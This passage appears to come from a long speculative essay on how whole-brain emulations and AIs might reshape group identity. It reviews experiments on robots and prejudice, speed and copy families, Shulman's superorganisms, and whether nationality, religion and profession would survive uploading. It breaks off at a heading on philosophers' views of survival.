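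In one experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about immigrants and members of other outgroups as doctors, politicians, military commanders or partners for their children. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and they rated the human outgroups 7.71 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In another experiment, 729 people played treasurer of an imaginary future community and shared out bonuses. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers when the community was entirely human, but $1.29 less when robots lived and worked there too. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, but the change was not statistically significant.

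Two further experiments tested whether panhumanism explained the change. In the first, people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. Then they sorted twelve human groups, such as Muslims, Catholics and left-wing extremists, into a box with themselves or a separate one. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in with themselves than the others did. In the second, 607 people chose a pair of circles to show how much they overlapped with humanity, and those who had read about robots chose pairs with more overlap.

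The effects on prejudice were small, with a pooled estimate of about a quarter of a standard deviation. About 57 percent of the time, a random participant who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than a random participant who had not, compared with 50 percent if thinking about robots made no difference. In the essay experiment, writing about robots did not reduce prejudice overall, although it increased panhumanism. The researchers suspect that their box-sorting task was so absorbing that it weakened the effect, or that the result was a sampling error.

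The design of some of the experiments may also have biased the results toward the hypothesis. In the last one, the text about robots asked people to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer. And someone who has just imagined a robot as a son-in-law may rate an immigrant more warmly only by comparison with the robot, without feeling any closer to humanity.

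Evidence from outside these experiments points the other way. Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* describes 12 studies that link resistance to automation with antipathy toward immigrants. Jackson and colleagues had found in a survey of 181 people that those most anxious about robots were the least prejudiced. However, before the main analysis they subtracted each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. This can produce a negative link by itself, because someone whose score for robots is above her own average must have other scores below it. They also found that, across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years saw larger rises in open prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. They suggest that robots unite people who see them as a distinct social group and divide people who see automation as an economic change that costs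 them jobs. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the conflicting results and haven't tested it.

Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to emulations. Everyone in these experiments, and every outgroup they rated, was a biological human. Jackson and colleagues explain the effect by pointing to what robots lack. Christians and Muslims may disagree, they write, "but at least both are made from flesh and blood". Latinos and Asians eat different foods, but they all eat. An emulation has no flesh and blood and doesn't eat. If robots produce the effect by making people notice their bodies, AIs built from scratch might bring biological humans closer to one another but lead them to group emulations with the machines. For the AIs to unite both kinds of human, they would have to remind people of something that emulations also have, such as a childhood, a family or a human sense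 of humor.

Biological humans may tend to see emulations as machinelike. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) describes six experiments in which people denied robots humanlike capabilities out of preference for their own species. An emulation in a robot body might face the same bias, regardless of its memories.

The robots that Jackson and colleagues used were also plainly not human. A machine that seems human might do less to bring people together, or even do harm. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes research led by Hye-young Kim in which the more socially and emotionally humanlike an AI seemed, the worse people treated real humans, as though those humans were more like machines. In the panel's terms, this would be a world with nearby AIs, where the shared category of biological and emulated humans has little advantage. AI that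 talks fluently and warmly already exists, so distant AIs may be the less common kind by the time anyone emulates a person.

### Groups as alliances

Kurzban and colleagues' alliance theory also competes with self-categorization theory's account of fit, in which people look for a pattern of similarities and differences. Kurzban and colleagues propose that people look for who acts with whom, and that similarity matters only because it often indicates this. On their account, shirt color matters only when people wearing the same color take the same side.

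The two accounts often lead to the same forecast, because people who act together tend to be alike. The forecasts differ when people cooperate with those they don't resemble, or resemble those they don't cooperate with. Suppose that emulations think alike about most things and differ a good deal from biological humans, but work in two rival companies, each with emulated and biological staff. The ratio for "emulation" would be high on a scale of opinions, so someone relying on fit would expect the line to run between emulations and biological humans. On the alliance theory, the line should run between the companies. Now suppose that emulations hold every kind of opinion and overlap with biological humans on all of them, but go on strike together over the price of computing time. The ratio on opinions would be low, yet on the alliance theory "emulation" should become a category that everyone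 notices, including emulations that took no part in the strike.

Defenders of self-categorization theory can reasonably reply that the side a person took is also a difference, and that counting it raises the ratio for "emulation" during the strike. But if theorists can choose which differences to count after seeing which boundary people used, the ratio can be made to fit any outcome, so it can't be used to predict one. Under the alliance theory, we at least know in advance what kind of difference should matter most.

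The disagreement matters most for AIs built from scratch. On the panel, their effect depended on how different they were. On the alliance theory, only whom the AIs worked with and against would matter. AIs that threatened both biological humans and emulations could bring the two together. A threat isn't necessary, though. Pietraszewski and colleagues found that peaceful cooperation was enough to weaken a boundary, so ordinary joint work between emulations and biological humans might do the same. But if emulations worked mostly alongside AIs, and biological humans dealt with them mainly as customers or inspectors, people might come to see emulations and AIs as one side. Emulations might see it that way too, even if they still had far more in common with biological humans.

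## Substrate, speed and copying as possible group boundaries

An emulation's substrate, its speed or the ease of copying it could become the line between "us" and "them". How likely that is depends on whether people notice the difference when they interact, whether it matches real differences in behavior, and who falls on each side. Only substrate puts every emulation on one side and every biological human on the other, because speed and copying would also separate emulations from one another.

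### Substrate

An emulation would not perceive its chips, just as people do not perceive their own neurons. It would perceive whatever body and surroundings its operators gave it. In a text message, a phone call or a shared virtual room, an emulation running at human speed might be impossible to tell from a biological human, because both would appear as words, a voice or an avatar. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to live and work in virtual reality, so meeting in these ways would be ordinary.

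People can treat a difference as fundamental without being able to see it. Psychologists use "essentialism" for the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Persecutors have singled out neighbors who looked and spoke as they did because of who the neighbors' grandparents were. People could easily treat running on chips the same way, since it is internal and sounds basic. But they could also locate a person's essence in memory and character. An emulated nurse who believed that would regard herself as the same sort of being as her living sister, so essentialism could strengthen the boundary or erase it.

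Substrate would also expose emulations to dangers that biological humans don't face. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind-theft, in which a thief copies an emulation and enslaves or tortures the copy, and he expects such thefts to provoke great moral outrage. If emulations in every profession and country wanted stricter computer security, and biological voters didn't want to pay for it, both sides would have a practical reason to notice who was emulated and who was biological.

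### What happens when people change bodies

Virtual-reality experiments give some idea of whether a new body changes a person's attitudes toward groups. For *Putting Yourself in the Skin of a Black Avatar* (2013), Peck, Seinfeld and colleagues recruited 60 light-skinned women at the University of Barcelona and assigned 15 to each of four conditions. In three conditions, the women saw a dark-skinned, light-skinned or purple virtual body in place of their own. It moved as they moved, and they could see it by looking down or in a virtual mirror. In the fourth, they had no virtual body but saw a dark-skinned figure in the mirror that moved independently of them. Each woman spent about 12 minutes in a virtual hallway, where six light-skinned and six dark-skinned virtual women walked past her.

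The women took an Implicit Association Test before and after. The test compares how quickly and accurately people sort faces and words when white faces share a response key with positive words and Black faces with negative words, and when the pairings are reversed. People who do better with the first pairing get a higher score, which researchers interpret as unconscious bias against Black people. Adjusted for how nervous the passers-by had made each woman, scores fell by 0.19 among those with the dark-skinned body and rose by a negligible 0.05 among those with the light-skinned one. White women in later experiments of this kind started at about 0.6, so the fall was roughly a third of a typical starting score.

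The results for the other two conditions were less clear. The women with the dark-skinned body differed reliably from those who merely saw a dark-skinned figure only after the researchers adjusted for nervousness. Among the women with purple bodies, scores changed so unevenly that the researchers did not think comparing averages was useful. This is unfortunate because the purple body is the closest match to an emulation's situation. The women felt that it was theirs about as strongly as the others did, but there was no existing group of purple people for them to join.

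Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body* (Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater, 2016) found a reduction in bias that was still present a week later, in experiments with 90 women in total. *I can see my virtual body in a mirror* (Marini and Casile, 2022) found a reduction only when the women could see their new body in a mirror, and that comparison rests on 24 people. *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias* (Banakou, Beacco and colleagues, 2020) found that white participants with a Black body showed more bias in an unpleasant virtual scene. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (Pyasik, Proverbio and Pia, 2023) found lower scores on the bias test but no change in the brain's response to words that contradicted racial stereotypes. *Perspective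 matters* (Higgins, Alcock and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 such studies and described the findings as contradictory and the methods as inconsistent.

People unconsciously copy the gestures and postures of in-group members more than those of outsiders. In *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias*, Hasler, Spanlang and Slater (2017) gave 16 white women a white virtual body and 16 other white women a Black one. Each woman took turns describing pictures with a white virtual partner in one session and a Black one in another. Bias scores changed by about the same amount whichever body the women had. The most relevant result is that the women copied the partner whose skin matched their virtual body more than the other partner, so white women with Black bodies copied the Black partner more.

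Hasler and colleagues conclude that the women had temporarily swapped in-group and out-group. The women may instead have imitated whoever looked like them without any thought of groups, much as people in the money-sharing experiments favored a stranger who had made the same arbitrary choice. Either way, what a person sees of her own body can influence whom she treats as similar within minutes. An emulation with a human-looking virtual body would be constantly reminded of its humanity, while one that worked in a warehouse robot would be reminded of how it differs from humans. The evidence for this is limited, because everyone in these experiments kept a human shape and knew that she would soon take off the headset.

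### Speed

Differences in speed would be easy to notice. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which is typical in Hanson's forecast, would wait almost seven minutes for each word from a biological human talking at 150 words a minute. The table multiplies some familiar delays by 1,000 and by eight, roughly the ratio Hanson expects between neighboring speed classes of emulations.

| What happens | Time on the clock | Felt time at 8 times human speed | Felt time at 1,000 times human speed |
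|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker pauses | 1 second | 8 seconds | 17 minutes |
| A caller waits on hold | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 17 hours |
| A friend answers an email | 1 hour | 8 hours | 42 days |
| A day passes | 24 hours | 8 days | 2.7 years |
| A year passes | 1 year | 8 years | 1,000 years |

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could not hold a live conversation with a biological human, but the two could write to each other. If its sister answered every email within the hour, the emulation would hear from her about as often as an emigrant heard from home in the days of sailing ships. Many emigrants stayed devoted to their families on that schedule, so long delays needn't end a loyalty. But the emulation and its sister could no longer do things together in real time, such as joking or working at the same table. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson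 writes that biological humans could watch recordings of selected events in the fast world but could not take part in them. Caplan answers that chief executives take part in their firms without following the details, and that humans could stay in charge of emulations in the same way. Caplan may be right about control, but workers don't always see the people in charge of them as part of their own group.

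Fast emulations would also gain experience that their biological friends lacked. Hanson told MIT IDE that an emulation might have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. At 1,000 times human speed, that career would last about five calendar weeks, so an emulation could retire while a biological friend was away on a long holiday.

An emulation could slow down to human speed to visit a biological human, who could not speed up to return the visit. After an hour's conversation, the emulation would return to colleagues who had lived through six weeks without it. It could instead send a copy running at human speed, but then the copy would be the one who had the conversation and kept up the friendship.

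Speed seems to reinforce the substrate boundary, but it would also divide emulations from one another. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that emulations who often talk to one another would benefit from running at similar speeds, so they would cluster at a few standard ones. Those that often talked to biological humans would run near human speed. An emulated teacher of biological children would run at the children's pace, and would find it as hard as they would to talk with a typical fast emulation.

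Even neighboring classes would have trouble talking, because at a ratio of eight, a slower speaker's words would reach a faster listener about three seconds apart. Steps of eight give classes at 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times human speed, so whole classes of emulations would lie between the human pace and the pace at which most work got done. Hanson also expects these classes to differ in rank, with faster emulations tending to be richer, win more arguments and hold the senior jobs. Speed would therefore go with visible differences in conduct, which makes a category fit.

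Distance would also divide emulations from one another. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they were within 15 kilometers of each other. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 37 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back, and such an emulation would experience this as a 37-second wait for each reply. Fast emulations in different cities would find it awkward to talk, which favors local groups over a worldwide community of emulations.

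Hanson expects old emulations to retire to low speeds, where they cost very little to run. Like biological humans in his forecast, they would earn no wages and would depend on the fast economy remaining stable and on the people in it respecting their savings. If people look for allies, a retired emulation might well see a biological pensioner as part of its group and a fast young emulation as an outsider.

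None of this would apply to the first emulations if they ran at or below human speed. The forecast of large speed differences also depends on hardware becoming cheap enough to run emulations much faster.

### Copy families

A copy family would be a new kind of group, whose members remember the same childhood. Hanson expects them to trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do today, and to borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as a unit. He also expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive families, whose members would discriminate against less common families. Each member would know that perhaps billions of people just like her were available to talk or to help. In another passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson says that emulations from large families might therefore feel like "expatriates" among other families.

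An emulation who identified with her copy family would find most other emulations as foreign as most biological humans. She might even find some biological humans less foreign, such as the mother all the copies would remember.

Caplan doubts that copy families would form. He expects emulations to be "robot-like", with little personality in the human sense, and to identify with their biological owners' interests and work on the owners' teams. A faithful copy of an ordinary person would resent being owned, but owners could choose to copy unusually docile people. If Caplan is right, the group boundaries would be between rival owners' teams, each including both emulations and biological humans.

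Anthropologists and psychologists call the strongest form of attachment to a group "identity fusion". In *Three Wishes for the World*, the Oxford anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse (2013) describes it as a visceral sense of oneness with the group, so that a threat to another member feels like a personal attack. He compares ordinary social identification, by contrast, to a uniform that people can put on and take off. When a group loses status, people who merely identify with it tend to drift away, while fused members become more committed. Fused members also see one another as irreplaceable and try to reform a wrongdoer instead of expelling him.

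Whitehouse traces fusion to shared hardship. In his account, people build their sense of self from memories, especially painful ones, and believing that another person has been through the same thing blurs the boundary between self and other. He and his colleagues surveyed Libyans who had experienced the 2011 uprising and found that the more distressing the fighting they had shared, the more fused they were. This is a correlation from one war, but if the explanation is right, copies should be especially prone to fusion, because they would have the same memory of the same pain, while a soldier can only believe that his comrade felt what he felt.

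The explanation also gives reasons to doubt that copies of the same person would form a close group. Copies share memories only up to the moment of copying, and each would share later hardships with whoever went through them too. Hanson expects whole teams to be copied at once, and a team of emulations of different people that had struggled through a difficult project might feel closer to one another than to their own copies elsewhere. Whitehouse also says that people typically fuse with two or three groups at most. An emulation might already be fused with its family and its country, leaving little or no room for its copies.

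Hanson doesn't expect emulations to think much about their copy families. He predicts that they would feel secure in that identity and so put more energy into identifying with their jobs, teams and associates. He also expects most social settings to include only one member of each family, to avoid complications. Copy families would then rarely have a high meta-contrast ratio, since an emulation would have no other family member present to resemble.

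Copies might also try to differ from one another. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) wrote that some copy families might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. He claimed that identical twins who live together are less alike than twins reared apart, and suggested that an emulation with a million copies would try even harder to be distinctive, including in its values. In her 1991 optimal distinctiveness theory, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed that people want both to belong and to stand out, and that they become most attached to medium-sized groups that let them do both. Members of a family of a billion near-identical people would feel that they belong but have little individuality, so they might be more devoted to a team or a branch of the family than to the whole.

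### Shulman's superorganisms

Economic competition could favor devotion to a copy family even if most people didn't naturally feel it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that a worker's output varies a great deal over a day, so an employer could save an emulation at its peak, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy when it finished. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. The method would work smoothly only with emulations that accepted deletion, since others would try to escape.

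The same willingness would speed up training. A group could teach a skill to thousands of copies in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. It would also solve problems of trust, because the group could test a saved emulation's loyalties exhaustively, make as many copies as it wanted, and delete each one before new experiences changed its values.

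Emulations that refused deletion would then have to compete with these groups. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an hour of computing costs $1 and competition has pushed an ordinary emulation's wage down to $1 an hour. A superorganism earns $1.50 from the same hour, so it rents more computers, and its demand raises the price to $1.20. The ordinary emulation now loses 20 cents for every hour it runs. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market. A country could forbid them, but it would risk falling behind countries that did not, and he thinks only effective global governance could stop the process.

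The argument's weakest step is from productivity to deletion. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* suggests that temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed. If computing use is proportional to speed, a copy that retired to a thousandth of its working speed would use a thousandth of the computing. People who would refuse deletion might accept that, and the superorganism's advantage would shrink. Some advantage would remain because retired copies would accumulate. If every task produced one, then after a thousand tasks the retired copies together would use as much computing as one worker. Running them more slowly would delay the problem.

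Shulman's argument is also weaker evidence about group boundaries than it seems, because he says the motive for self-sacrifice isn't essential. Some emulations might accept deletion because they think they survive in their copies. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. But his other examples include a soldier who would die for her country again and again, as long as copies of her could carry on her life's projects. Her loyalty is to a country that may include many biological humans. Competition would reward her willingness to die, but it wouldn't necessarily shift her loyalty to her copies.

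Frequent deletion might even preserve old loyalties, much as an inability to learn would. A copy that started each morning from the same saved state and was deleted that evening would never live as an emulation long enough to develop a new sense of "us". But the group would have to save new versions whenever its members learned something useful, and each new version could carry a small change in attachment along with the new skill. Market pressure could also work against loyalty to biological humans, since a group that spent its profits on them would have less to spend on copies.

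Superorganisms also fit poorly with identity fusion. Fused people are willing to die for the group, as Shulman's argument requires, but they see its members as irreplaceable, while a superorganism depends on replacing them every hour. An emulation could reconcile the two by treating the saved version, rather than any running copy, as the one that must not be lost. People have never had to think about a person that way, and studies of existing groups can't show how many would manage it.

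Shulman imagines a conflict between two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where striking first would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but he argues that for a superorganism that could soon replace its members, it would be no worse than everyday deletion. Such a group would be dangerous to any outsider, emulated or biological.

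### Which boundary would matter when

If the first emulations are few and run at about human speed, substrate will be the only one of the three boundaries that could matter much. It would probably be faint in daily work, because these emulations would spend their time with biological colleagues in settings where it didn't show. But Brewer's theory suggests that members of such a small and distinctive group would identify with it to some degree. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the original brain, and if the emulations saw this as a shared ordeal, Whitehouse's account would predict strong bonds among them. The boundary would be strongest when something harmed emulations as a class, such as a wave of mind-theft, because no other category would match the set of victims. In 1994, Hanson advised against singling out uploads for especially heavy taxes or treating them as property, because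 he thought revolts come mainly from sharply segregated groups.

Once many emulations ran hundreds of times faster than people, speed would probably matter more day to day than substrate, because it would determine who could talk, work and become friends with whom. Biological humans would be in the slower group, along with retired emulations and those whose jobs kept them at human speed.

Copy families would matter most where members had to trust one another without outside enforcement, as in lending money, keeping secrets or risking their lives. Cheap, unregulated copying would strengthen these families, while limits would keep them small. Their effect on relations with biological humans is the hardest to predict, because it would depend on whose brain was copied.

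Biological humans would be most isolated if all three boundaries coincided, so that every fast mind was an emulation from one of a few families and every slow mind was biological. Emulations living at human speed would prevent this by giving biological humans emulated colleagues and neighbors who shared their pace. Running one would cost about a thousandth as much as running a typical fast emulation, so their number would depend mainly on how much paid work there was for them at that speed.

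## Nationality, religion and profession after uploading

Suppose a company scans the brain of Helena, a Catholic surgeon from Recife, Brazil, and starts the emulation the next morning. As Hanson told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, someone would first have to convince her that she was an emulation, because psychologically she was the original person a day before. She would probably pray in Portuguese and worry about her patients before she thought about computer chips. Her old categories would be highly accessible, or ready for use, because she had used them for decades.

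An emulated surgeon's national, religious and professional identities would fade only if she went a long time without using them while some other category explained more of her daily life. That might happen if her colleagues spoke only English, her parish removed her from its register and nobody needed an operation. She would also have to be able to learn, which a frozen emulation could not do. Hanson thinks that running at new speeds, travelling the world over communication lines and talking to her own copies would change her, but only gradually.

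Some people do enter a new bodily or legal category as adults, and researchers have asked them what they now call themselves.

### Adults who acquire an impairment

Bogart, Rottenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Who self-identifies as disabled*, surveyed people in the United States online and analyzed the 710 who reported at least one impairment. They left disability out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting mainly people who already identified as disabled. Only 12 percent of the 710 agreed that they were a person with a disability, according to Oregon State University, where Bogart worked. The figure is low partly because the conditions included allergies, anxiety and migraines, which many people would not consider disabilities.

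The people who did call themselves disabled tended to be older and poorer, to have more severe impairments and to have experienced more stigma. Severity and stigma were the strongest predictors. Stigma explained part of the effect of severity, because people with severe impairments reported worse treatment, and people who reported worse treatment were more likely to call themselves disabled. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the stigma or the label came first, and people who already see themselves as disabled may be quicker to notice discrimination.

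Many people who seem to qualify as disabled reject the label. Half of the people interviewed for *Cancer Survivors’ Disability Experiences and Identities* said they were not disabled, although many had lasting restrictions that would objectively count as a disability. One was furious to find cancer on a list of disabilities in a job application. The Soweto patients in *Social aspects of living with rheumatoid arthritis* divided their lives into before and after the illness, yet about half said they were not disabled. Some of the academics in *Experiences of researchers with disabilities at academic institutions in the United States* began to identify as disabled only decades after their first limitations, and others doubted that they had suffered enough stigma to claim the identity.

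Helena might likewise accept that she was an emulation without making it an important part of her identity, at least while people treated her well. But kind treatment could also make it more important to her. *Someone Like Me* cites research in which workplace accommodations and government assistance led disabled people to identify more strongly with disabled people as a group, as discrimination did. A special government office for emulated citizens might have the same effect on them.

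The comparison with disability is weakest on the question of degree. Someone with a bad back can reasonably wonder whether it counts as a disability, but a person would either be an emulation or not. Uploading might also free a person from pain or paralysis, so some emulations might welcome the label.

### Deaf people and cochlear implants

Many deaf people belong to a signing community with its own culture, which they mark by writing "Deaf" with a capital letter. Some of them see cochlear implants, electronic devices that stimulate the hearing nerve, as a threat to that culture. *Identity construction among deaf adolescents and young adults* describes the psychologist Neil Glickman's model of four deaf identities. Culturally hearing people live by the norms of hearing society, culturally marginal people are unsure where they belong, people with an immersion identity are uncompromisingly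 Deaf, and bicultural people combine pride in being deaf with a balanced view of the Deaf and hearing worlds.

Studies don't show that cochlear implants simply give deaf people a hearing identity. *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects* found the existing studies inconclusive, though implant users tended toward a hearing or bicultural identity and non-users toward a Deaf one. *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants* describes an American study of adolescents that found the same difference on average, but 40 percent of each group were bicultural.

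Identity seems to depend on the company people keep as well as on the implant. The review cites research in which deaf adolescents at mainstream schools identified less with Deaf culture and more with hearing culture. Some implant users who didn't sign felt at home in neither culture. An emulation could likewise feel at home in neither group if it ran too slowly to keep up with other emulations and had no robot body for joining biological friends.

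Implants resemble uploading because they are a technology inside the head that changes which community a person can easily join. But they bring a person closer to the majority, while uploading would take her further from it, at least at first. Many people in these studies also got their implants as children, by their parents' choice. The Deaf community already had languages and schools, whereas the first emulations would have no established culture of their own to immerse themselves in. Of Glickman's four identities, the uncompromising one would therefore be the hardest for them to adopt.

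### Migrants

Migrants are the closest match for an uploaded person, whose surroundings and legal status change while her memories stay the same. The UK's Office for National Statistics (2014) reported how the 7.5 million foreign-born residents of England and Wales described their national identity in the 2011 census, which allowed more than one answer.

| Time since arrival | Only a non-UK identity | Only UK identities | Both |
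|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 to 10 years | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 11 to 30 years | 35% | 59% | 5% |
| Over 30 years | 23% | 74% | 3% |

Each row of the table describes different people, so the change within one person's life is probably smaller than the table suggests. Many recent arrivals were students or temporary workers, and migrants who never settled would have gone home before they could appear in the lower rows. Some of the earliest arrivals came from Commonwealth countries whose citizens had received British nationality under a 1948 law. Still, *Culture clash or culture club* (Manning and Roy, 2010) also found that new arrivals almost never think of themselves as British and that more do so the longer they stay.

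They found that migrants from poorer and less democratic countries made the change faster. By analogy, someone who was ill or oppressed in biological life might come to identify as an emulation sooner than a prosperous surgeon.

Among foreign-born residents who had lived in the UK for more than 30 years, 77 percent claimed a UK identity, compared with 39 percent of Irish migrants who had been there that long. Irish citizens have largely the same rights in the UK as British ones, and ONS gives this as a likely reason why so few take British passports. Equal rights may also explain some of the difference in identity, though the history between the two countries surely explains some of it. If Helena kept her full rights as a Brazilian, she too would have little to gain from calling herself something else.

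Few migrants claimed both kinds of identity, which seems to conflict with the 40 percent of deaf adolescents who were bicultural. The difference most likely comes from how researchers asked. Questionnaires that measure two attachments separately will pick up people who have both, while people filling in a form tend to give one answer. Even on the census form, though, the share of the whole population naming both a UK and a non-UK identity rose from 0.9 percent in 2011 to 2.0 percent in 2021, according to ONS's *National identity, England and Wales* (2022).

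Migrants have children who grow up in the new country, and attachment to it deepens with each generation. In an earlier version of their paper, Manning and Roy (2007) found that the grandchildren of immigrants were more likely than the children to think of themselves as British. Copies of Helena would have no such generations. Even a copy of a copy would remember Recife as if she had just left, so every copy would be a first-generation migrant. A national identity could therefore last longer through copying than through ordinary descent.

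Running at high speed, however, could wear away national identity quickly. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 30 years in 11 days. If the change depends on how long a person has lived in her new surroundings, Helena's sister could come back from a two-week holiday to find that Helena no longer thought of herself as Brazilian.

### Whether a state would keep its citizen

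Helena might feel Brazilian even if Brazil no longer counted her as a citizen. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, distinguish whether she would experience herself as the same person from whether others should give her the same roles, rights and duties. They argue that both depend largely on other people, and they compare uploading to the succession of Dalai Lamas, in which a community accepts a child as the same person as his predecessor. Bamford thinks there is no truth about identity beyond what people believe, while Danaher suspects that this leaves something out.

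The argument is hard to dispute for citizenship, because a state decides who its citizens are. If the scan destroyed Helena's brain, a registrar would ordinarily record a death, and her citizenship would end. Brazil could keep her as a citizen only if it decided that she had not died and its courts treated an emulation as a legal person.

Copying makes the decision harder. If a thousand copies of Helena applied for passports, all of them would have the same claim. A state that accepted every copy would let anyone with enough computers create voters. If it accepted only one, the other 999 would be stateless, even though they remembered the same childhood there. The state could also give the copies one shared vote, which would treat the whole group as a single citizen.

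Another country might offer emulations a nationality of their own, perhaps to attract the companies that run them. Helena might then have to choose between that nationality and her current one. Indian citizens already face this choice because, as ONS notes, India doesn't allow dual nationality.

### Whether a religion would keep its member

Religions have more varied rules about who belongs. The Catholic Church teaches that baptism leaves a permanent mark on the soul, so Helena's membership would depend on whether her soul had moved to the emulation. If it had, the Church would have to decide whether one soul could be in a thousand copies. It would also have to decide whether she could receive communion, since she could eat only virtual bread. In Islam, a person joins by sincerely professing the creed. An emulation could profess it too, but scholars would still have to decide whether an emulation's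 profession counted.

Hanson expects most faiths to adapt to emulation. In passages from *The Age of Em* that broncobilli (2016) collected in *rituali e religione*, he points out that most major religions are thousands of years old and have adapted to almost every change since they began. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because faiths that failed to adapt have mostly disappeared and so aren't counted. He also gives the example that if an emulation split off a short-lived copy that then sinned, Christians would have to decide whether the original had sinned too, especially if it could have foreseen the sin.

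Robin Hanson thinks emulations would probably be more religious than people are today, because he expects their lives to resemble those of farmers, who tended to believe in powerful gods who enforce social norms. He adds that strict and seemingly arbitrary rules bind members of a group to one another. But more religious regions are less innovative today, so he thinks emulations would be less religious if innovation mattered enough to their economy. These arguments extend patterns among biological humans to a very different society, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

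Regular practice might do more than doctrine to keep Helena Catholic. A weekly Mass in virtual reality would remind her that she was Catholic, whatever theologians had decided about her soul. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 19 years between one Sunday and the next, so it would need a different schedule.

### Whether work would keep a profession alive

Surgery would be a poor occupation for an emulation, since other emulations would have no biological bodies to operate on. Helena could still treat biological patients through robot arms if she ran near human speed, but otherwise she would have to retrain. Hanson told Fitch that companies would first scan people in occupations with many potential customers, such as software engineers and lawyers, and would soon switch to younger people who could adapt to new kinds of work.

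Hanson expects emulations to earn barely enough to exist and to work for at least half of their waking hours. Occupation would therefore be among the categories they used most, but their occupation might differ from the one they had before uploading.

A job done by copies of a few people might not feel like a profession. Hanson's summary of his book describes training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times. If copies of three people did all the world's tax law, calling an emulation a tax lawyer would mean little more than that it was a copy of one of the three. Biological lawyers from different backgrounds recognize one another as colleagues because they have gone through the same training. Copies of one lawyer would have trained only once, as one person, so their professional pride might be hard to distinguish from family pride.

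Losing a job could make being an emulation more important to a person's identity. In *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness*, retired people with impairments had about five times the odds of identifying as disabled that employed people did, after adjustment for personal characteristics and the number and type of impairments. Perhaps work gives people another way to define themselves. But people with the most severe impairments are also likely to retire earlier, and the adjustment may not fully account for severity. If work does have this effect, a surgeon who could no longer operate would be more likely to think of herself as an emulation than one who still practiced.

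### How selection would change the mix

Helena could keep her identities after uploading and they could still be very rare among emulations if, as Hanson expects, most emulations descended from a few hundred people. Suppose 300 originals were chosen at random from the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. That would be one for every 27 million, and most countries have fewer people than that. A country of 10 million would have about a 31 percent chance of having at least one original. The chance would be about 42 percent for a faith with 15 million followers and 3 percent for a trade that employs one person in 10,000.

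Hanson expects the first people companies scan to be highly productive, willing to accept a destructive scan, already known to those companies, and living where the law allows it. If a church condemned destructive scanning as suicide, it might have a billion biological members and hardly any emulated ones. Employers might also prefer some loyalties to others. A worker who insisted on visiting her biological family at human speed would be expensive, while religious people might appeal to employers because, as Hanson notes, they tend to be more productive today.

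If only one member of a group were uploaded, the group's identity among emulations would merge with that of a copy family. For example, if Helena were the only Brazilian whom companies chose, every Brazilian emulation would be a copy of Helena. There might be billions of them, but they would all share one person's idea of Brazil, with one hometown and one set of opinions about Brazilian politics.

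The later switch to scanning younger people could weaken these identities further. Hanson expects most emulations after the first wave to remember a young childhood, perhaps a biological one, and then a life spent mostly as an emulation. Someone scanned at eight would have a language and perhaps a religious upbringing, but no profession. Maehler's (2021) meta-analysis found that young first-generation immigrants identified moderately with their culture of origin and less with the country where they now lived, so leaving early need not erase the first attachment. But most young migrants have relatives who still speak the language and cook the food. A scanned child might keep its national identity only if its parents were uploaded too, or if they were willing to visit a child who lived much faster than they did.

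## Whether biological humans would accept emulations as persons

Brazil, the Catholic Church and Helena's hospital would each have to decide whether to go on treating her emulation as one of their own. Those decisions involve three others that people easily confuse: whether to accept the emulation as a person, meaning someone whose interests count and who can hold rights; whether to accept it as the same person, the Helena who married her husband and signed her mortgage; and whether to accept it as human, a member of the broadest group people call "us".

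People can say yes to one of these questions and no to another. Helena's husband might be certain that the emulation is his wife and yet feel that she is no longer human. A judge might rule that it is a person, but a new one with no claim to Helena's house. Most of the evidence bears on only one of these questions, so a survey about survival, for example, provides little evidence about rights.

### Philosophers on survival

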